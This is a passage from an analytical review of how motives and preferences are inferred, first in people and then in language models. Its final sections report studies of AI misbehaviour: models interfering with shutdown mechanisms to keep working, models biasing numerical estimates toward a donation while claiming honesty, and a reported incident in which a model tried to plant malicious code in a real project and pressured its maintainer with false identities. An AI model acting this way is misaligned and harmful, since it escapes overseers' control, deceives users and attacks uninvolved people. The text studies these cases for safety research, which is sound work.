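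In a third experiment, 121 men listened to recordings of a student who spoke for or against racial segregation and had a list of other people's arguments to draw on. They too inferred the student's attitude from a speech the student had been told to give.

These readers may have been reasoning sensibly, because the writers still decided how to argue. Suppose that two in three of Castro's admirers could write a convincing defence of him, but only one in three of his critics could. A convincing defence would then double the odds that its writer admired him, even if an instructor had demanded it. Jones and Harris raised this possibility, and expected the effect to vanish if someone read out a speech he had been handed. But they had deliberately made the exam answers mediocre, with a few familiar arguments, so the answers should have revealed little about the writer. They concluded that readers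 take account of constraints but probably not enough. They could not show that any particular estimate was false, because they had made up the writers.

Readers also disagreed a lot about the attitude of the student told to defend Castro, which they put at 44 on average. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for the student told to attack Castro. Some readers apparently took the defence at face value, while others almost disregarded it.

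According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers have replicated the effect for over 30 years and with attitudes toward subjects other than Castro, though mostly with American students. In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found it among Koreans too, but when they made the constraints on the writer more obvious, the effect shrank for Koreans and not for Americans. How far observers misjudge someone therefore depends partly on who the observers are and how easily they can see what constrained the person. Someone who hears that Ana's doctor told her to walk more might still conclude that she loves the coffee at the farther café.

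### Shoppers who could not say what moved them

One way to learn someone's motive is to ask them. Anscombe thought that people can usually say why they are acting without inferring it, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people's explanations of their own choices are often inferences.

In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

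In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. The pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, from 10% to 20%. For example, students who had memorized "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

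People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one experiment, students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Among those whose version described her messy crib, 86% said that this passage had increased the emotional impact. But students whose version left it out found the extract just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain why they chose a pair of stockings or named a detergent by asking themselves what would plausibly make someone do so, as a stranger could, rather than by looking inward for the cause. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to judge a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen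 the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements.

The women who had read the applicant's file and the outsiders gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate when the judgement was about the applicant's intelligence. Their answers correlated with the facts' actual effects at 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the outsiders. For how much the readers liked her, how sympathetic she would be and how flexible, the readers' correlations with the actual effects were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

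These correlations are less decisive than they look. Each compares averages for only five facts, so one unusual fact could change it greatly. The averages also hide differences between individuals. If the spilled coffee made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, both might report this correctly, and the average effect would still be zero. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of the Bellows data found clear evidence that the women had some access to those processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

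Position is also an odd answer to "Why did you choose that pair?" Suppose a shopper handled the stockings from left to right, and the last pair felt softest to her. She wanted good stockings, believed these were the softest and pointed to them for that reason. "They're softer" would then correctly state what appealed to her about them, and Davidson could say that her belief caused her to point. She would be wrong about the stockings and would not know why they had felt softer, but she would be right about her reason. The experiment can't distinguish her from a shopper who pointed first and thought of softness only when the interviewer asked.

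This defence is weaker for people's beliefs about what caused their actions. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having a seizure if they thought that others could hear it too. However the researchers put the question, participants denied that the presence of others had affected them. A man who stayed in his seat because he thought the seizure was a prank may have told the truth about his reason. But he didn't know that he would probably have got up if he had thought no one else could hear, so he only partly understood what caused his action.

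### Defending a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could not show that any one shopper was wrong about why she chose a pair. Some shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair even if it had been placed elsewhere. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) proposed a method for continuing this research, called choice blindness.

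In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and said which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

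Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including those they identified afterwards, the figure is at most 26%. They did no better when the faces looked very different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch if someone had tried it.

Participants explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others praised a smile that belonged to the face they had actually chosen, so some trace of the original choice had survived.

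These explanations show that people can give a false reason without any sense of making it up. They don't show that people usually make up their reasons even when nobody has tricked them, a more radical possibility that Johansson and colleagues mention. After a switch, someone who has forgotten which face she picked may describe what is attractive about the one in her hand. When nobody switches the photographs, the face in her hand is the one she responded to, so the same kind of description may well be a true account of why she picked it.

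Choice blindness also occurs with taste and smell. In a later study by the same group, people tasted jams and smelled teas, and noticed no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, produced the reverse error. People confidently rejected a face they had wanted, because they had reached it through an incorrect action. The rejection changed their later preferences, so a mistake about one's own choice can become partly true.

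Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students to see whether people do better with help. After most switches, the experimenter asked why the student had chosen the photograph, as before. After one switch per student, he left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. He asked her to recall what she looked at first when choosing, how she looked at it and what happened next, and he avoided asking why. Students detected 80% of the switches after these interviews, compared with 33% without them, although they had to remember the faces for much longer.

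The interviewer knew which photographs he had switched, and might have unintentionally helped participants notice. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that they checked the transcripts and that he never suggested anything about the faces. Hints alone probably don't explain a difference this large. It shows that participants often still had the memory of their choice and that asking only "Why?" had failed to bring it back.

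Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' detailed accounts of how they chose are reliable. This is harder to accept, because a student may remember correctly that she chose the woman with earrings and still be wrong that the earrings attracted her. To test that, researchers would have to vary the earrings, or at least compare her account with a record of her eye movements, as Petitmengin and colleagues suggest.

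### Whether there was a preference to report

In the photograph experiment, people had at least chosen one face before they explained the choice. Sometimes it is less clear that there is a settled preference to report. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
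- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing such bets. They first chose one from each of six pairs, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet in 51% of cases but put the higher price on it in only 12%. Almost three-quarters of the students priced the long shot higher *every* time they had chosen the safer bet. They rated the strength of their preferences in these cases at about 3 on a scale where 4 meant "very strong", so they had not been indifferent.

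Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. Changing how much a bet could lose affected only which bet people chose, and changing how much it could win affected only their prices.

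The result held even when participants had reason to be careful. In a third experiment, 14 students made each decision three times, were reminded of their earlier answers and then played for real money on a roulette wheel. They still chose the safer bet but priced the other higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

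Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects what they construct. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that a student *really* preferred one of the bets before he had to choose or name a price.

In all three experiments, students chose the safer bet more often but more often put the higher price on the long shot. Mistakes in expressing a ranking could explain this pattern only if they ran in one direction. With random mistakes, if most students ranked the long shot higher and each answer was more likely to be right than wrong, the long shot should have come out ahead in both tasks.

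A better answer is that choices reveal how people rank the bets and prices distort that ranking, because turning a bet into a sum of money is an unfamiliar task. Economists recently asked people the same questions many times and found that people's choices were fairly consistent with one another, as were their prices, and that the conflict was mainly between choices and prices. This counts against the view that people invent each answer afresh, but it doesn't show that choices reveal the real preference better than prices do, since people may give too much weight to the odds when they choose.

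*Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020) discusses another result of the experiment with social security numbers. Whatever their number, almost everyone offered more for the better of two bottles of wine. They seem to have had an order of preference but no fixed price, a pattern Dan Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness.

The gamblers also had motives. They wanted to win money and disliked losing it, and both motives would have explained what they did. But until someone asked, they may not have settled how much extra risk they would accept for a larger prize. So the evidence for constructed preferences counts more against inferring an exact reward function than against inferring a motive. A program given only the students' choices would rank the bets differently from one given only the prices they put on them, and neither ranking would reliably predict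 the other kind of answer.

### What asking Ana can add

Suppose an observer infers that Ana walks on to avoid her former colleague, and she confirms it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about how people explain themselves, her agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because she and the observer may both have relied on the same general belief that people avoid those they have quarrelled with.

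But Ana also has information that the observer lacks. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have a great deal of private knowledge, and think they will usually identify the real influence correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and no other cause seems as likely. Someone hit by a stranger, for example, knows why he dislikes the stranger. Ana knows that she quarrelled with the man in the near café, or that she made a promise last winter, and an observer may have heard of neither.

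Her answer is least dependable if she walks on from habit. A habit gives her nothing to notice at the corner, and "I like their coffee" sounds like a much better reason. The observer would then be checking a plausible guess against another plausible guess. (Researchers who ask language models to explain themselves have a similar problem.)

Most of these experiments used unimportant choices among things people had only just seen. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions, and someone who has spent months deciding whether to leave a marriage has gone over her reasons many times, often aloud. She is unlikely to forget which option she took, but she could still be wrong about how much each reason moved her, as Kietzmann's Adrian was about his generosity. The bystanders who stayed in their seats show that even a serious decision can depend on something the person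 would deny.

An observer can make Ana's answers more informative by asking about particular mornings soon afterwards, and by asking what she saw and thought before asking why. He can also ask what would change her route, then wait to see whether she is right. Suppose she says she would use the near café if her colleague moved away. If she still walks past it for a month after the colleague has gone, her behaviour gives the observer a reason to doubt her explanation that the explanation alone could not have given him.

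## Behavioural tests of whether language models have beliefs and preferences

An observer can question Ana about her walk only a few times before she gets tired or starts repeating herself. With a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers can present the same choice hundreds of times, or change one word and start again, without one attempt affecting the next. They can therefore come much closer than any observer of Ana to the unlimited record of choices that the proofs assume.

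### What would have the motive

A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, changing the numbers slightly whenever a prediction is poor. They then train it further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly, until it usually replies as a helpful assistant would. Some developers also publish a description of the character they are aiming for, though training may not have produced that character.

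The network produces each reply in a conversation from the text so far. It can run thousands of other conversations at the same time, none of which affects this one. Suppose someone asks it to play a character called Ana, and it writes, "I would rather not meet a man who has breakfast in the nearby café." If anything here has a motive, it might be the network, this conversation, or the character Ana.

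Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss which entity associated with a language model, if any, would be a mind. Their strongest candidates are what they call a virtual instance, which is roughly a single running conversation, and characters, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which a model produces them. The answer affects what counts as evidence. If each conversation is a separate mind, answers from 500 conversations are more like a survey of 500 nearly identical people than a long record of one person.

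### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same thing. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease, read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly a werewolf, and read about two conditions in a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

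They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. The model answered one with a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by picking a range. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked whether to screen the patient, and twelve also set a standard, in one of three ways:

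- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

These three are equivalent for anyone who only weighs how bad each outcome is against how likely it is. Smolin and Wilder used each with four different standards, corresponding to thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

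They linked the hidden number z, which lies between 0 and 1, to each decision by the formula

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)],

where P is the probability that the model says yes. Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour whatever, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's unrestricted planner can turn any reward function into any policy. The model's numerical estimates fix the scale, because the formula for them makes their average equal to z.

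Suppose z is 0.3 for a patient, and two models both switch from declining the bet to accepting it at 20%. The first model, with a β of 3, accepts 83% of the time, while the second, with a β of 0.5, accepts only 57% of the time. Both usually accept, as they should when z is above 20%, but the second model's belief predicts its choice much less well.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They inferred z from a model's three estimates of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

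A harder test used a version of the formula fitted on two domains and two ways of setting the standard to predict answers in the third domain, with the standard set in the third way. This still worked well for the strongest models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to screen a patient under an equivalent rule. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost no such difference, and their numerical estimates alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

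Smolin and Wilder also examined whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Estimates given after different reasoning still predicted the model's decisions, but estimates given after the same reasoning usually predicted them better. In this respect, the conversations resemble people who had the same education but thought about a problem separately.

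This is strong evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models gives an observer predictive understanding of them, at least in decisions of this kind. For an interpretationist, it also comes close to showing that the models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't claim that much, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

### From beliefs to wants

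In twelve of the thirteen decisions, this method can infer only what the model believes, not what it wants, because the instructions specify what matters, such as how bad it is to miss a sick patient. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes beliefs as given and infers only preferences.

The thirteenth decision, whether to recommend screening, comes closer to testing what a model wants. If the model starts to recommend screening once the probability of disease reaches 10%, it is behaving as though a missed case were nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. This threshold might reflect something like concern for patients, but the same one could also come from a medical guideline in the training text or from cautious advice having earned better ratings.

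Other evidence suggests that models are less consistent when they have to decide for themselves how much an outcome matters. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' choices between risky options are stable when the prompt makes it easy to calculate an expected value, but unstable when it mentions only a quantity, such as revenue or a number of trips, and leaves open how much a low result matters. In three such cases, changes to the prompt shifted the models' measured attitude to risk by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalized scale. The paper suggests that the model decides afresh each time whether to pursue the highest figure or hold back for some unstated ethical reason, because the prompt doesn't settle this.

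Another experiment tested a model whose preferences the researchers already knew. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains, a model that must answer with a single word or letter gives each possible answer a score and picks one with a probability that depends on the scores. This is exactly the formula for noisy rationality. The researchers trained a model to two different levels of risk aversion, and their method recovered both from choices the model had not seen in training. So an observer can correctly infer a preference from a model's choices if the preference has the form the method assumes. But the scores belong to answers such as "A" or "B", and it is a further inference that they measure how much the model values the outcomes. The method also measures preferences before the model has reasoned about its choice, and reasoning may change them.

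### Consistent choices among 500 outcomes

The best-known claim that models have values of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented the options in both orders and counted how often each one won. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that

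P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and spreads of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1% of sets. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

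Some of the values were alarming. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve, a × ln(number) + b, for each country. From the curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although such a model may deny valuing people differently if asked directly. The logarithm makes these ratios very sensitive to gaps between the curves, so a modest but steady lean in the answers can look like a shocking moral conviction. If two countries have the same a, a gap of only 2.3 times a becomes a tenfold difference in the value of a life.

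Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, accept that one can fit a utility function to the choices but doubt that this shows much. Their test assumes that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might range from people being free to worship only at home to being free to worship anywhere. They compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times.

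When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the rungs with an unrelated outcome, every rung did at least as well as the worse rungs in only 59.5% of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. A person would be inconsistent in the same way if they agreed that more freedom is better than less, but chose a little freedom over a new park and the park over more freedom.

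This standard is strict, because one answer in twenty can make a whole ladder fail. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models' choices followed a statistically reliable trend in 77% of cases. The models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, but do not rank outcomes as exactly as a utility function implies. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 did better when they could reason first, but size made no consistent difference. With reasoning on, the middle-sized version passed 74.3% of the time and the largest 58.6%.

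### Changing the order, the labels and the permitted answers

A model's preference may also depend on how researchers ask for it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between a short-term and a long-term option, then swapped the order of the options or relabelled them x and y instead of a and b. In several model families, swapping the order reversed more than half of the answers when the delay was between one and five years.

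Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results. This keeps a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference for either outcome, but it makes the habit look like indifference. A model that always answers "A" would seem to value any two outcomes equally, however different they are.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios, much as economists compare what people say they prefer with what they buy. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the gap between the two depends on whether models may decline to choose. When models may say that they have no preference between principles, their remaining answers match their forced choices in scenarios much better. When they may also stay neutral in the scenarios, many answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so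 often that the match disappears. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers also ranked bets differently when choosing and when naming prices, but unlike the models, they had money at stake.

### Doing the task one chooses

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice in an imaginary scenario has no consequences for the model, so they had each of 20 models do the task it chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They picked the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of work required the same length of output. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They would pick a question with an unwelcome honest answer only about one time in seven if the alternative was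 equal in other measured respects.

Nearly all the models also favoured what Wang and colleagues call leisure questions, choosing them over almost everything that real people had asked. To create these questions, the researchers let models write freely, which produced mostly contemplative essays, and then derived questions that would prompt similar writing.

"Leisure" and "tedium" name motives, which the experiments don't establish. A model that picks a question because the answer is the kind of text the model tends to produce resembles Ana walking to the farther café from habit as much as it resembles her going there for pleasure. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a stable disposition to choose, and warn that a feature they did not label may be driving the choices. They also found, unlike Ajayi and colleagues, that more capable models are more consistent. The two tests differ,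 since a model can avoid cycles without ranking every version of an outcome correctly. For occupational tasks, the trend in cycles largely disappeared once Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias towards the first or second option.

### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model's preferences were motives, it might work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices, which predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know the outcomes compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with entries written for a low-ranked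 one. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models were able to do better, since entries written after a plea about how important it was to do well won 76.8% of the time. The sponsor also made a difference, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The rankings predicted which outcome a model would pick in a questionnaire but not how well it would work to bring that outcome about.

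This doesn't show that the models have no preferences. A person may sincerely want a charity to save otters rather than badgers without writing a better essay for the otters. But if the models' ranking reflected motives, those motives had no detectable effect on their work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in games. Preferences fitted to models' answers to questions did not reliably predict the outcomes of their final moves, and the most consistent discrepancy was in how much money they kept for themselves.

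Other experiments suggest that preferences sometimes affect what models do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for an undecided user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had ranked higher in a separate conversation. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

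Betley and colleagues also asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet under which a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted somewhat towards that side. In one run, the donation required a figure under 40 million. In a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that the model was being honest.

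The researchers changed only which side of the threshold helped the good cause, so their results are evidence about what causes the answer as well as a way to predict it. They are weaker evidence about motives. Claude models gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting to a user thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than to one considering OpenAI. The models may have been favouring their developer, or Anthropic's name may have led them to draw on more hopeful writing in the training text. Betley and colleagues acknowledge the risk of attributing the wrong values. The experiment with random choices is more convincing because they measured the preference separately instead of inferring it from the bias it was meant to explain.

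### Apes and actors

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think researchers have been too quick to find human motives in language models. They compare claims that models scheme (covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unintentionally prompted the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

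Terrace had asked what the signing would look like if Nim had learned only that making signs brings treats. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to ask the same kind of question about models. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, then presented its wrong answers as a warning that models may hide their abilities. A model that merely follows instructions would also answer wrongly. In other studies, a model is told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down, and its wavering between the two looks like a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a model that is told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better, a case where wavering would worry nobody.

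Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence of scheming because they take the danger seriously, and they don't deny that models could scheme. Some later experiments meet this demand. Zhou and Ackerman checked that their models could improve their work before concluding anything from the fact that they hadn't, and Betley and colleagues compared prompts that differed in one detail.

They also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly, even in improvised scenes, doesn't reveal a wish to hurt anybody, and the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do at home. But the comparison holds only if the motive would have to belong to the actor. If one of Beckmann and Butlin's candidates is the right one, a character might have motives of its own. When a model plays the same assistant in nearly every conversation, the assistant's motives would be the ones that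 matter to users. An observer would still need to know when another character might replace the assistant.

### Guessing at unknown drives

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an animal is usually trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can often work out what it believes from what it does. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, and anyone who knows two can make a reasonable guess at the third. With a language model, an observer may know only its actions. The model's first training rewarded predicting text well, but Smith and colleagues compare saying that it wants to do this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals do not think about.

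In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays once it is outside. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the learned habit becomes the more likely explanation. A researcher can run many such tests on a model, but each new scenario may change what the model believes or lead it to play a part, and it can be hard to tell which has happened. We catch people lying when their actions contradict their words, but in plain conversation a model produces only words, so two contradictory statements don't show which one it believes.

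Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer this by showing that, in some well-defined decisions, an observer can work out a capable model's beliefs, one of the missing parts of the triad. Smith and colleagues themselves think it often helps to treat a model as having beliefs and goals, for example when a programmer realises that it "thinks" a project uses different software. They also suggest studying models that act as well as talk, such as those that write and run code.

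Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a broader reply, arguing that on most leading theories, language agents already have beliefs and desires. These agents are programs that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. This behaviour fits the theory. Interpretationists, who attribute the beliefs and desires that best make sense of behaviour, could hardly explain those conversations without mentioning the party. On theories that tie desire to pleasure, the agent might still lack desires if it cannot feel pleasure.

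The argument is strongest for agents like this one, and less clearly covers a chatbot with no stored goals. It also depends on theories of mind that Block's machine calls into question. But the Smallville agent avoids the problem of unknown drives, because its designers wrote the goal into its description. A researcher could delete that sentence and see whether the invitations stopped. An observer who inferred the goal from the conversations could check the answer this way, and could be right about both what the agent would do next and what caused its behaviour. If asked what would be good about the party, though, the observer might be able to cite only the sentence in the description.

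## Investigations of why a language model did what it did

The Smallville agent's designers had written its goal into its description, so a researcher would know which sentence to delete. When a model does something nobody asked for, there may be no such sentence. Investigators then have to think of motives that could explain the act, work out how the model would behave under each motive if some detail were different, and rerun the situation with that detail changed. Weber's historian could only imagine the changed situation, but researchers can restart a model from a record of the moment before the act as often as they like. They can also question the model or examine its internal activity.

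### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research gave models a simple task and told them partway through that their machine was going to shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

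A model that resists being shut down may be trying to preserve itself, but it may also resist only because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off, or because it treats the instruction to finish as more important than the shutdown notice. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's researchers tried to tell these motives apart. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked, and found a misguided attempt to achieve what it took to be its main goal. When they then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

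This rules out a wish to survive strong enough to override a clear instruction, at least for Gemini in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a weaker wish. If Ana's employer sent her to the near café to collect a parcel, she might go in and still want to avoid the man inside. Some commentators also thought that the original worry remained even if the innocent explanation was right. Almost any task gives a model a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and an instruction about priorities removes that reason only if somebody has foreseen the conflict.

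Some models may have had a different motive from Gemini's. Palisade had already tried telling models that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. This clearer instruction reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed. The thirteen-model study also found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd if the models were simply working out which instruction ranked highest, since developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more weight.

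The way researchers build such scenarios also limits what an act reveals. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, which reports the comparison with signing apes, quotes Aengus Lynch on another 2025 test, in which models tried to avoid being replaced. If a model found a harmless way to do this, such as writing to the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the prompt to rule it out. A model's behavior when only one option is left reveals something about its limits but much less about what it wants, just as an essay written to order reveals little about its writer.

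### An attack on someone the model called simulated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get the data by permitted means, it tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas".

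Perhaps the model attacked only because it mistakenly thought the maintainer was simulated. If so, it resembled Ana in the story where she wrongly believes that the near café is shut, and correcting the belief should have changed what it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces an investigation of this, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

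During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet, then let the model continue. Another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs from the same summaries, they instead asked the model about the maintainer.

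After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. A correctable false belief therefore cannot explain the attack, at least at that stage.

The model may not have believed the additions. Its answers suggest that it did, but they came from separate runs, and being asked whether someone is real draws attention to the matter in a way that an unfinished task does not. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from those that are only available, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Mythos 5 may have been able to say that the maintainer was real without using that judgement while it worked. In these reruns, the models that attacked reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11–57% of their runs with an attack,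 depending on the model.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues were concerned that it attacked at all. But the prohibition usually stopped the model, while information about a victim did not. This is a clue to the motive, because an agent intent on finishing its task and restrained mainly by rules it had been given would behave this way.

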